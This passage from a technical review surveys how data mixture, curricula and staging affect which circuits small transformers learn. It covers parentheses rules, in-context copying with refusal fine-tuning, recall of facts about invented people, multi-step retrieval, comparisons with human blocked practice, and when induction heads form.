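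The prediction about "almost nested" strings could still be right for practical purposes without settling this. The susceptibilities identified a type of string that nobody had an obvious reason to try, and adding it eliminated the matching rule. A skeptic could reply that the intervention was very large. Only about 500 in 100,000 random strings are "almost nested", but they made up more than a third of the rejected strings in the modified data. About 3,700 in 100,000 random strings are "almost equal", so adding copies of those changed their frequency by a smaller factor. Wang and Murfet think this is why adding them had a weaker effect.

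The two interventions also differed in size. The "almost equal" set reportedly lost 67,100 strings and gained 76,000, which would make it larger than the other two data sets unless one of the numbers is a mistake. A cleaner test would add each type in several small amounts and check whether $\lambda$ changes in proportion. It would also include a control with the same number of repeated copies of ordinary rejected strings, since repetition reduces the variety of the data.

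### Odds, order and the final rule

Wang and Murfet changed which data the networks trained on, so their result is evidence about the data mixture, not order. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found the same kind of effect in a language task. Their networks turned statements into questions, and all the training questions fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb, and the other uses the grammatical structure to choose which auxiliary to move. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

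The training data also included statements that the network only had to copy. When none of these had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, all 50 seeds failed to learn the grammatical rule. When all of them did, most seeds learned it. When only some did, the runs that settled scored either 0% or 100% on the OOD test, and the share of runs at each score depended on the mixture. Other runs swung between the two rules throughout training, so their final scores depend partly on when training stopped.

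In the terms used here, both experiments show a change in odds, which is a stronger result than susceptibilities gave in another setting. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to generate grids with an unbroken path of occupied cells from bottom to top. Susceptibilities indicated that grids with fewer occupied cells would teach this most easily. Training on more of those grids sped up learning and training on fewer slowed it, which is a speed effect. A later section covers Wang and Murfet's use of susceptibilities to change when induction heads form.

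OOD scores identify the rule a network follows but give less information about how the network computes it. Li and colleagues found attention heads that track where a string breaks the matching rule, and networks with such heads usually followed that rule. Forcing the attention to spread evenly lowered the OOD score for one type of head but raised it for another, so the second type had been making the network follow the rule less, even though networks with these heads usually followed it. Two networks with the same score may therefore use different circuits. Wang and Murfet judged their retrained networks by OOD scores, without examining the circuits.

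It is also unknown whether the shift in odds would survive further training on the original data, since the added strings stayed in the mixture for the whole run. To test this, one could train on the "almost nested" data first and then on the original data for much longer. A strictly Bayesian learner should return to roughly the original odds once the original strings greatly outnumber the others. Gradient descent might not, because a network that already classifies every training string correctly receives only a small gradient, as in the two-cue example. The network's rule could still change, though, since Li and colleagues' matching networks often settled on their rule long after they had learned to classify the training strings.

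## Introducing tasks together or in turn: shared and separate circuits

Wang and Murfet changed the share of networks that learned each parentheses rule, but they did not examine the circuits behind the rules. For the copying task from the first section, Bruijns and colleagues changed the share of networks that learned each solution and also examined the circuits.

Each string in the task has five symbols, drawn at random from a set of 50. If the context shows `kqzbn:k` and `fhdsi:f`, the rule is to copy the first symbol, so the answer for `jaegm` is `j`. If it shows `kqzbn:n` and `fhdsi:i`, the rule is to copy the last symbol, so the answer is `m`. In the staged arm, copy-last sequences made up 90% of the training data for the first 10 passes through the training set. Their share then fell steadily until pass 90, and copy-first and copy-last sequences had equal shares for the last 30 passes.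 The balanced arm had equal shares throughout.

### Stuck between two answers

The balanced networks soon scored 50% on new sequences, because they had learned to choose between the first and last symbols but not which of the two was right. Most of them never got further. Bruijns and colleagues also tried several other mixtures:

| Training data | Networks that generalized |
|---|---|
| 90% copy-last, moving to equal shares | 100 of 100 |
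| Mostly copy-first, moving to equal shares | 30 of 30 |
| Equal shares throughout | 22 of 100 |
| Constant 85:15 mixture, in either direction | 5 of 5 |
| New sequences every pass, 90% copy-last moving to equal shares | 19 of 20 |
| New sequences every pass, equal shares throughout | 0 of 20 |

The constant 85:15 mixtures show that staging was not necessary, although networks trained on them learned more slowly. The researchers call this an implicit curriculum, because a network trained on an unequal mixture learns the more common task first. The order in which the network learns the tasks may therefore matter more than the order of the data. Training other networks on exactly the same sequences as the staged networks, but in shuffled order, would show how much staging adds.

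A network cannot memorize sequences that never repeat, so the earlier results on task diversity would suggest that more of the balanced networks should generalize when trained on new sequences. None of the 20 did, and the chance of that would have been less than 1% if the true success rate had stayed at 22%. Bruijns and colleagues suggest that partly memorizing the fixed sequences may help in-context learning to form, much as the two strategies in Singh and colleagues' networks helped each other.

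These runs also show that a balanced network can fail without memorizing, by staying on its 50% plateau. The copying runs lasted 120 passes, or about 37,500 steps. Singh and colleagues' induction-head network also stayed on a plateau at about 50% before its loss suddenly dropped, so some of the balanced networks might have succeeded with more time. The gap between 100 and 22 successes is a difference in the odds of success within a fixed number of steps, and some of it could be due to delay.

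In further runs on two-layer and four-layer networks, the researchers varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, width and starting mixture one at a time, with 10 seeds per setting. Balanced networks generalized consistently at some settings, and staged networks at many more. Single-layer networks could not solve the task.

### A default and an override

Bruijns and colleagues removed the second layer's attention from the networks that had generalized. The staged networks then scored 99.1% on copy-last and 2.06% on copy-first, while the balanced networks fell to about 50% on both.

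Without second-layer attention, the staged networks seem to copy the last symbol by default. A network that always did this would score 100% on copy-last and 2% on copy-first, because the first and last symbols match by chance in one string out of 50. The staged networks came very close to both figures. They seem to need second-layer attention to find out when the context calls for the first symbol. The balanced networks have no such default, so without this attention they are roughly guessing between the two symbols.

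Activation patching gives a more detailed picture. The researchers corrupted each sequence by switching its context labels to the other rule and keeping all the strings the same. The networks duly switched rules, and their accuracy on the original answer fell from at least 98% to less than 4%. The researchers then restored one internal signal at a time from the clean run and measured recovery as

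$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{patched}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

A score of 100% means the restored signal was enough to bring back the original answer. An attention head's *values* are the information it copies from the positions whose keys match its query.

| Signal restored in the second layer | Staged, copy-first | Staged, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
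|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention keys | 81% | 39% | 100% | 99% |
| Attention values | 20% | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the feed-forward layer | 55% | 89% | 0% | 0% |

In the balanced networks, both tasks depend almost entirely on the keys, through which the context changes where the second layer attends. In the staged networks, copy-first depends mostly on the keys and copy-last mostly on the feed-forward layer. Direct logit attribution showed the same split.

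The two routes in the staged networks are not fully separate, however. Restoring the keys and values together recovered both tasks completely, so information about which rule applies seems to reach the final position only through second-layer attention. Bruijns and colleagues explain that the first layer has already written the last symbol to that position, where the feed-forward layer can read it. They describe each route as the main pathway for one task, with some ability to solve the other. The results would also fit a default answer that the second layer overrides when the context requires it. This would still differ from the computation in the balanced networks, which have no default to override.

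Recovery from restoring the feed-forward input also varied among the staged networks, with a standard deviation across seeds of 37 percentage points for copy-first and 24 for copy-last. Some of these networks probably relied on this layer much more than others.

### Teaching a network to refuse one task

The difference between the circuits affected later training. Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned each network to output a refusal symbol on one task while still answering the other. They trained for three passes through 20,000 new sequences, 90% from the task to refuse and 10% from the task to keep, at one-thirtieth of the original learning rate.

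Both kinds of network learned to refuse the chosen task. Early in fine-tuning, the balanced networks also often refused the task they were supposed to keep, and their accuracy on it fell and then recovered. The staged networks rarely refused that task at any point. This *overrefusal* occurred whichever task the networks had to refuse. It was temporary, so a researcher who looked only at the end of fine-tuning could have missed it.

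A simplified calculation shows why shared representations would cause this. Let $v_1$ be the network's final internal vector on the task to refuse and $v_2$ the vector on the task to keep. The score for refusing is the product of that vector with a readout vector $u$. If fine-tuning changes only $u$, a small step that raises the refusal score on the first task adds a multiple of $v_1$ to $u$. The refusal score on the second task then changes by

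$$\Delta\,\text{score}_2 = h\,(v_1\cdot v_2),$$

where $h$ is the size of the step. If the vectors are nearly identical, the second task's score rises almost as much as the first's. If they are at right angles, it doesn't change. The researchers found that the two tasks' vectors pointed in nearly the same direction in the balanced networks and were almost at right angles in the staged ones.

Real fine-tuning changes more than the readout. Patching the fine-tuned networks showed that refusal used the components that had mattered most for the original tasks. In the second layer, these were the keys in balanced networks, and the keys, values and feed-forward layer in staged networks.

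If shared circuits cause overrefusal, networks with more specialized components should refuse the wrong task less often, whatever their schedule. Across all two-layer runs, the correlation between specialization and peak overrefusal was −0.70. In four-layer networks it was only −0.21, so specialization explained about 4% of the variation. The effect may be much weaker in deeper networks. These correlations pool runs with different schedules and settings, so they do not establish how much of the link is causal.

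Larger models provide related evidence. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 135 million and one billion weights to acquire a capability, then fine-tuned them on something else. A model's performance right after the first stage of training did not reliably predict how much of the capability survived the second. Two models with similar scores can therefore respond differently to later training, as the staged and balanced networks did. This supports the practical concern about fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that separate circuits are the reason.

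### Selection and training time

The circuit comparison includes all 100 staged networks but only the 22 balanced ones that generalized, and those 22 may be unusual. For example, some initial weights might lead quickly to a shared pathway and others slowly to separate ones. Under balanced training, only the first group might generalize within 120 passes. The balanced networks in the comparison would then all have shared pathways, even if longer training would have produced both kinds.

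The runs with other settings help with this problem, because at some settings balanced networks generalized reliably and little selection was needed. Specialized components were rare in balanced networks across these runs, but the networks that had them also refused the wrong task less often. Staging therefore seems to change how likely each kind of circuit is, though balanced training can still produce separate circuits. A further check would be to compare staged and balanced networks that started from the same 22 sets of initial weights.

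It is also unclear how long the difference lasts. Both arms finished on the same equal mixture, and the circuits still differed after the staged networks had trained on it for 30 passes, or about 9,400 steps, which is reasonable evidence that the difference does not vanish as soon as the mixtures match. Both kinds of network already solve the task almost perfectly, so, as in the two-cue example, little error is left to push one circuit towards the other. But the difference could still fade with more training, since in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' networks lasted for hundreds of thousands of steps before it faded. Training both arms on the equal mixture for ten times as long, with ablations along the way, would be a much stronger test of a mechanism effect.

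*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) studies a different task, in which networks can rely on a shortcut that fails on some inputs. In networks with enough capacity, data imbalance was associated with a first-layer attention head changing from a shortcut circuit to a more robust one. The paper describes this evidence as correlational and leaves direct interventions to future work.

### Rules in an artificial language

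In their second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues gave every schedule the same total amount of each kind of data, which makes it a better test of the effect of order. They trained four-layer transformers on short profiles of people, with features such as name, job, city and pet. Five rules linked these features. One required anyone named Alice to be a builder, and a higher-priority rule required anyone with a pet crane to be a doctor, so an Alice with a crane had to be a doctor.

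In the balanced arm, 40% of training sentences broke the rules throughout pretraining. In the staged arm, the share rose from 5% to 80%, also averaging 40%. Both arms had 800 passes of pretraining, then 200 passes of fine-tuning without any rule-breaking sentences. Each arm had 20 seeds.

After fine-tuning, the networks in both arms almost never broke the rules when generating sentences freely. The researchers then tested them on 250 prompts, each designed to trigger one rule, such as a profile that names Alice and stops just before her job. The staged networks gave less probability to rule-breaking answers than the balanced ones did. This advantage held as the number of rules increased from 5 to as many as 40, and it largely did not depend on the exact learning rate, depth or batch size.

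Three more schedules help to explain the result. One reversed the staged schedule, lowering the share of rule-breaking sentences from 80% to 5%, and the other two kept it at 80% or 5% throughout. At the end of pretraining, the reversed networks followed the rules better than the staged ones, as the recency effect would predict. After identical fine-tuning, they followed the rules worse. They did about as badly as the networks kept at 80%, while the staged networks did about as well as those kept at 5%. Recency cannot explain this change in ranking, so the early data must have had an effect that lasted through both later pretraining and fine-tuning.

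The staged and balanced networks differed internally by degree. To apply a rule, a network has to use the earlier word that triggers it, such as the name Alice. Both kinds of network attended to this word mainly in their early layers, but the staged networks attended to it more strongly in the first layer. Blocking that attention caused more rule violations in the staged networks than in the balanced ones. Copying the first layer's attention output from a sentence that triggered a rule into one that didn't also had a larger effect in the staged networks. None of these interventions made the sentences ungrammatical.

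The first layer's weights settled earlier than those of the other layers on both schedules. The early, mostly rule-following data could therefore have shaped that layer before rule-breaking sentences became common. More fine-tuning might still remove the difference, since fine-tuning was only a quarter as long as pretraining.

### Blocked and interleaved practice in people

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people. In *blocked* practice, a person works on one task for a long stretch before starting the next, while *interleaved* practice mixes the tasks from trial to trial. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) asked people to learn by trial and error which trees would grow well in each of two gardens. Leaf density mattered in one garden and branch density in the other. People who had practiced one garden at a time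 did better on a later test that mixed the gardens than people who had practiced them interleaved, even though the test was more like the second group's training.

*Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2023) reviews evidence that blocked practice helps people keep the two rules apart. Brain scans after blocked training showed the relevant features of the two tasks along separate directions of neural activity, similar to the nearly perpendicular task vectors in the staged networks. Summerfield is also an author of the network study, so this similarity probably helped motivate that study.

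Blocking helps people learn some tasks, and interleaving helps with others. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) summarizes an experiment in which people learned to sort objects into categories. Blocking helped by about half a standard deviation when a simple rule on one feature defined the categories, while interleaving helped by about a third of a standard deviation when people had to combine two features. In another study, people had to work out how an object's color and shape determined its position, then apply this to new combinations. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people managed it, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved practice.

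Russin and colleagues reproduced the advantages of both blocked and mixed examples in one network. When the network could work out a rule from examples in its input, it did better if related examples were grouped in blocks. When it could not, it made more errors and updated its weights more, and it did better with mixed examples because blocks made it forget. The researchers had built in the blocking advantage by first training the network on tasks with simple rules and blocked examples. Two older language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, also did better with blocked examples in the prompt, without being specifically trained to. Their weights were fixed, so these results concern the order of examples within an input. In the copying task, by contrast, each sequence follows a single rule, and the schedule changes the mixture of sequences across training.

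### Why plain networks can show the opposite

Ordinary networks often do worse with blocked training than with interleaved training. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on a simplified version of the tree task, with an input indicating which task applied. After interleaved training, the network was perfect on both tasks and represented them along separate directions. About 20% of its hidden units responded selectively to the relevant feature of one task. After blocked training, the network had forgotten the first task and treated that task's inputs as if they belonged to the second.

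A similar contrast appears in predicting the next event in a sequence. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* models a task with two sets of sequences that contain the same events in different orders, so a learner must work out which set is in use. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) reports that people did much better after blocked training, while a standard recurrent network did better after interleaved training. That paper's own network infers the current context and keeps separate representations for each context, and it reproduces the human result.

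Interleaving therefore produced separate representations in Flesch and Nagy's network and a shared pathway in the balanced copying networks. Two differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **A task that never disappears:** the staged copying schedule always included at least 10% of the rarer task, so the network kept practicing both. In the blocked tree task, the first task vanished completely, which is when forgetting is worst.
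- **An explicit cue:** the tree network received a signal naming the task, which made it easy to switch different units on and off. The copying networks had to infer the task from examples, and when they learned both tasks at once, they did so through the same attention pathway.

Adding an explicit cue to the copying task would test the second explanation. If balanced networks then developed separate circuits, that would mean the need to infer the task had caused the shared pathway.

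Flesch and Nagy's team made their network behave more like people with two changes. The first made the task signal sluggish, so that part of it carried over from earlier trials. If half of the signal carries over from one trial to the next and the tasks strictly alternate, the signal for the current task settles at 2/3 and the signal for the other at 1/3, so the cue is never clear. In a long block, the two signals approach 1 and 0. The second change was a *Hebbian* learning step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. It tied each task signal to the hidden units that carried that task's relevant feature, which protected the first task while the network learned the second.

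With these changes, interleaving led the network towards one rule for both tasks, and blocking kept the tasks separate. In the 2022 preprint of this work, a model with separate task representations fit the network best after blocked training, while a model that favored inputs with the same answer in both tasks fit best after interleaved training. This result matches the copying networks more closely, but those networks needed neither a sluggish signal nor a Hebbian step, so the two results probably have different causes.

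Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield point out that strictly separating representations prevents harmful interference between tasks but also reduces useful transfer. A cook learning a new recipe, for example, benefits from knowing others. The staged networks were easier to fine-tune on one task without disturbing the other, but for the same reason they might gain less on one task from training on the other.

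## Forming a prerequisite circuit first: factual recall and multi-step retrieval

In Bruijns and colleagues' copying task, a network can learn either rule without the other. In some other tasks, a network makes almost no progress until it has formed one particular circuit. Training data that help that circuit form sooner could save a lot of time, even if the network ends up learning the same solution.

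Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this by training networks on short biographies of invented people, usually 64,000. Each person had a unique name and six random attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and current location. The biographies had one sentence per attribute, in random order, and every sentence gave the name before the attribute, as in "Ana Lucia Brandt studied at Oxford". The network could not infer one attribute from another, so it had to recall each one from its weights.

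The researchers trained an 8-layer transformer with 44 million weights. They wrote 25 wordings for each attribute and held back five of them for each person. Testing on the held-back wordings shows whether the network has learned the fact or only memorized a sentence. They also calculated a baseline, the loss of a network that has learned nothing about individual people. With 200 equally likely universities, for example, such a network would give each one a probability of 1/200, for a loss of $\ln 200\approx5.3$. An average loss below the baseline means the network has learned something about particular people.

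### A plateau while the recall circuit forms

Training went through three phases. The network first learned which values each attribute can take, which brought its loss down to the baseline. The loss then plateaued for a long time before the network began to learn facts about individuals. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues take this as a sign that the network needs to see several biographies of a person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. Larger transformers and a recurrent network went through the same phases.

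Earlier research on language models suggests how they recall such facts:

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at the last name token.
2. Feed-forward layers look up what they have stored about that name and add it to the vector there.
3. At the position just before the answer, a late attention layer attends to the name and copies over the attribute that the sentence asks for.

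The third step also affects how quickly the network learns. When the network predicts the wrong university, the correction passes back through the same attention weights. If attention is spread over the whole sentence, little of the correction reaches the name, and the feed-forward layers store the fact slowly.

To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference network and saved copies of it at various steps. They then trained a new network from the same initial weights. For each biography, they ran one saved copy alongside the new network and replaced the new network's attention patterns with the copy's. The rest of the new network learned as usual. This *attention patching* differs from the activation patching described earlier, which changes a single run of a finished network.

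The new network learned the facts without a plateau when it used attention patterns saved after the reference network's plateau. Patterns saved later in the plateau generally worked better than those saved earlier. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than an untrained network's, probably because the network at first attends to the words that indicate the type of attribute and neglects the name. Because the new network started with no stored facts, these results are strong evidence that attention was the bottleneck. However, the two networks had the same initial weights, so the test doesn't show whether the patterns would help a network with a different seed.

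*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to token frequency. Template words are much more common than any one name, so the network first learns what they predict and attends mostly to them. Knowledge about names builds up during the plateau, but accuracy doesn't improve until the network has learned every token the answer requires. This explanation fits the poor early attention patterns, but the patching result suggests that slow storage of facts is not the main cause of the delay.

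### Skewed data, then uniform data

If the recall circuit works for anyone, a network should build it faster by seeing a few people often. Zucchet and colleagues made the $i$-th person appear with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people.

However, a skewed distribution slows the third phase. With 64,000 people and $\alpha=0.7$, the most common tenth of people account for almost half of the biographies. Over 16,000 steps of 128 biographies, the rarest person appears about 10 times, compared with 32 times under a uniform distribution. The final test weights everyone equally, so once the circuit exists, the model should store the most facts when trained on uniform data. The best fixed distribution was more skewed when training was shorter or the population was larger, because the plateau then took up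 more of the run.

Changing the distribution during training avoids the trade-off. In the *warm-up* schedule, the network trains first on a subset of people and then on everyone, and each person in a stage appears equally often. The researchers tried subsets of 2,000 to 32,000 people and four lengths for the first stage. Networks trained on the best of these schedules stored more facts than those trained on the best fixed distribution, particularly when the population was large and a network trained on uniform data was only starting to learn individual facts.

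With 128,000 people, the best schedule had a long first stage with many people, so Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the network needed to see the rest at all. They trained a network on only 83,000 people, and it recalled 97.7% of their attributes, or 63.3% over the whole population. The network with the warm-up reached 94.9% over the whole population. Each figure seems to come from a single run, but the gap is too large to be explained by the random seed.

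Raising $\alpha$ above 0.8, which concentrated the data on even fewer people, lengthened the plateau again, probably because the network overfitted to the most common ones. Fine-tuning a trained network on new people only made its recall of the original ones collapse within a few hundred steps, although its attention patterns hardly changed. A small feed-forward network with no attention showed a similar collapse. The circuit therefore seems to carry over to new people, but the stored facts are easily lost. The warm-up schedule limits this loss by keeping the first group of people in the data during the second stage.

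Two other studies found similar trade-offs. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) trained models with 410 million and one billion weights on biographies mixed into ordinary text. The models learned facts faster when only a quarter or half of a set of Wikipedia biographies was kept. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), models trained on more diverse data started with lower factual accuracy but later overtook those trained on less diverse data. Both studies show that the better data mixture can depend on how long training lasts, though neither involves staging.

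### Why repetition shortens a plateau

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain the effect with a small model. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors of dimension $d$, and the answer depends only on the last one. The model has to learn to attend to that vector and also how to transform it into the answer. Let $w$ measure how far it has learned the transformation, and $\Delta a$ how much higher the last vector's attention score is than the others'. Both start at zero, and early in training

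$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{d\,\Delta a}{dt}\approx\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}.$$

At first only $w$ can grow, because attention gets no useful signal while $w$ is zero. After that, $w$ and attention speed each other up, much like the two weights in the mode equation. The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to $T\sqrt d$.

If the last vector is the same special vector in a fraction $p$ of the sequences, the model learns the transformation for that vector quickly. This improves its attention, which then helps it learn all the other vectors. The plateau shortens by a factor of about $\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}$, which is about four when $d=64$ and $p=0.5$.

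In this model, the weights change before attention does, whereas the biography networks seem to form their recall circuit before they store facts. The two results may be compatible, because the small model learns one transformation for all inputs and doesn't have to store a separate fact for each person.

In an experiment with standard transformers on a task that requires an induction head, repeating the same few queries across sequences made the models learn up to twice as fast, even when the test had no repetition. Repeating the relevant item within a sequence made them learn up to four times as fast. Too much repetition taught them to choose the most frequent answer in the sequence, which doesn't work on the test.

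### Learning a chain one step at a time

In the biography task, a network needs one circuit before it can store many facts, while in multi-step retrieval, each step depends on the one before. Given "b = 2, e = b, h = e" and asked for h, a network has to go from h to e, from e to b, and from b to 2. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained transformers on an abstract version with four such chains mixed in each input. With a single step, this is the ordinary induction task.

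Muşat compared training a network to output only the last item of each chain with training it to output every item along the way. The second target gives the loss a term for each step, from easy to hard, which Muşat calls an *implicit curriculum*. A network can learn the first step before the others, even though all the terms are present from the start and the inputs and their order do not change.

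Without the intermediate targets, all 64 networks, which had between one and eight layers, failed on chains of only three steps. Each ended with a loss above 0.7. A network that ignored the question and output the average of the four possible answers would have a loss of 0.75, so these networks had learned very little. With the intermediate targets, networks learned chains of five steps if they had enough layers. In every run, the loss fell for the first item, then for the second, and so on.

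To see how the circuit formed, Muşat followed a 24-layer network with one attention head per layer as it learned four-step chains. Little happened for about the first 450 of its 800 passes through the data. Then an induction head formed abruptly, using layers 14 and 21, and retrieved the first item. A head in layer 22 soon reused that head's output to find the second item, and heads in layers 23 and 24 followed for the third and fourth.

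This supports the idea that the first circuit is a prerequisite, but the failed networks trained for only 10,000 steps. They might have succeeded much later, although Wang and colleagues' theory suggests that longer chains could take extremely long to learn. The intermediate targets also give the network more information about each input, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning order.

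### A later test with staged questions

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) compared staged and mixed training in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. Their networks, the size of the smallest GPT-2, learned facts about 500 people, such as who Jennifer's instructor is. The networks then had to answer questions with up to four steps, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", without writing out the intermediate steps.

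One arm trained only on questions of the target length. For the four-step task, the other two arms also got 32,000 two-step and 100,000 three-step questions. One arm mixed these in from the start, and the other trained in stages, with shorter questions first. All arms trained for the same number of training steps. The table gives accuracy on new questions, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Three-step, 40,000 questions | Four-step, 100,000 | Four-step, 1,000,000 | Four-step, 2,000,000 |
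|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target length only | 3.1% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Mixed | 11.2% | 3.7% | 7.2% | 100% |
| Staged | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Staging therefore cut the number of four-step questions needed from two million to 100,000, while mixing the same easy questions with the four-step ones hardly helped. On a smaller dataset, mixing helped, but less than staging.

This contrasts with Wang and colleagues' result that a mixture works about as well as a curriculum. Memorization is a more likely explanation for the difference than a shortage of easy questions, which made up more than half of the mixture with 100,000 four-step questions. The networks saw a fixed set of questions many times, so they could have memorized the answers to the four-step questions before forming the circuit for working them out, as in Nguyen and Reddy's race. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation.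 Their staged runs also restarted the learning-rate schedule at each stage, which may have contributed to the gain.

Activation patching showed how the circuits formed. It was run every 1,000 training steps, using questions with a different person at one step of the chain. In the network trained only on four-step questions (two million of them), the circuits for the first three people in the chain appeared together at around training step 17,000. In the staged network, whose training included 100,000 four-step questions, the circuits formed one stage at a time, each building on the last.

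### Did the final circuit change?

None of these studies compared the finished circuits of networks trained with and without the curriculum in a way that could settle this.

For the biographies, the warm-up most likely only speeds up learning. Networks trained on uniform data also reach the third phase, and the warm-up helps most when training is short for the size of the population. Indirect evidence also suggests that a circuit formed on some people works for others. Zucchet and colleagues trained a network on eight groups of people in sequence and used it as the reference for attention patching. Its attention patterns became useful early, and later groups generally became easier to learn until the falling learning rate slowed training. But they did not examine the final circuits of the warm-up networks. The warm-up and uniform networks both end on the same uniform data, but the learning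 rate falls almost to zero, so this final phase is a weak test.

In Muşat's task, the networks trained without intermediate targets learned no circuit to compare with those of the networks trained with them. As with parity, the curriculum determined whether networks learned the task at all in runs of this length. Even if both groups had learned it, comparing one network from each would not have been enough, because the three networks Muşat reverse-engineered were trained with the same intermediate targets and their circuits still differed after the first head. Each used four heads, although three would have been enough.

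In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, staged training may have done more than speed up learning. Networks in both of the arms they examined looked up the people in the chain layer by layer, so staging seems to have changed how the circuit formed more than what it computed. But those networks also had very different amounts of data. Comparing the staged and mixed networks with 100,000 four-step questions is more informative, because the mixed ones may have memorized their training questions. Training both for much longer on the full mixture, at a learning rate high enough to change the weights, would show whether the mixed networks eventually build the lookup circuit.

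## Reweighting text to speed up or prevent induction heads

In Muşat's retrieval task, an induction head formed first and the later lookups reused its output. Language models trained on ordinary text also form induction heads early. Researchers have tried to make these heads form sooner, or prevent them from forming, by changing how much repeated text counts in the loss. Knowing what determines when induction heads normally form helps in judging the results.

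### When the heads form in ordinary training

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences in each update) and the context length $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). At every checkpoint they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. The score stays flat, climbs and then levels off, so they fitted three straight lines to it and took the first bend as the moment of formation. Across 35 models, the number of updates before that bend was roughly

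$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the numerator is about 574,000 and the denominator is $2.79\times73.5\approx205$. Induction heads should therefore start to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. In three runs with different seeds, they started to form after about 3,200 updates on average. The table repeats the calculation for other settings.

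| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million |

Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 halves the predicted number of updates before induction heads form but nearly quadruples the number of tokens. An experiment on data order therefore has to keep $B$ and $C$ the same in every arm, or its results will also reflect this effect.

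Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and seven billion weights. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, but this overstates the equation's accuracy because both counts include the factor $BC$. In a stricter test, the equation predicted updates for models left out of the fit and explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. The timings are coarse for large batches because the team saved checkpoints only every 100 million tokens after the first 100 million.

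The equation may stop working for long contexts. It predicted that going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens would cut the number of updates by 35%, but the observed cut was about 11%. In another set of runs, the longest contexts seemed to delay induction heads. A longer context gives the network more repeats to learn from, but it also puts more distracting tokens between a repeat and its earlier occurrence. The researchers suggest that the distraction eventually outweighs the benefit of the extra repeats, though they are not sure that the reversal is real.

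### How much repetition the text needs

The equation has no term for the text. To test the text's effect, the researchers varied the share of training sequences that contained at least one repeated *bigram* (a pair of neighboring tokens). With more repetition, the score rose more steeply and finished higher. The rise also started earlier, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). When only 30% of sequences had a repeat, no induction heads formed.

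They then split repetition into two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. *Reliability* is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat and the cat ran", two of the seven words are repeats, so the frequency is 2/7. The second "the" is followed by "cat" again, but the second "cat" is followed by "ran" instead of "sat", so the reliability is 1/2.

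Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial sequences, one for each combination of the two quantities. The words followed each other with roughly the probabilities of real English, and the researchers controlled repetition in the second half of each sequence. Heads formed above a boundary that is approximately

$$P_B=0.156\,P_A^{-0.378},$$

where $P_A$ is frequency and $P_B$ is reliability. At a frequency of 0.1 the required reliability is 0.37, and at 0.5 it is 0.20. The boundary is soft, and some heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3. Reliability matters more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produced heads, but the reverse did not, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases.

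The formula does not carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token stretches of the web text from the first experiment, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on these stretches did form induction heads. One likely reason is that the artificial data spread repetition evenly, while natural text concentrates it in certain passages. The researchers leave open whether an even rate is a sensible imitation of language. The Pile, a mixed collection of text used to train many language models, is far more repetitive. With the same tokenizer, its average frequency is 0.34 and its average reliability is 0.35, which puts it above the boundary.

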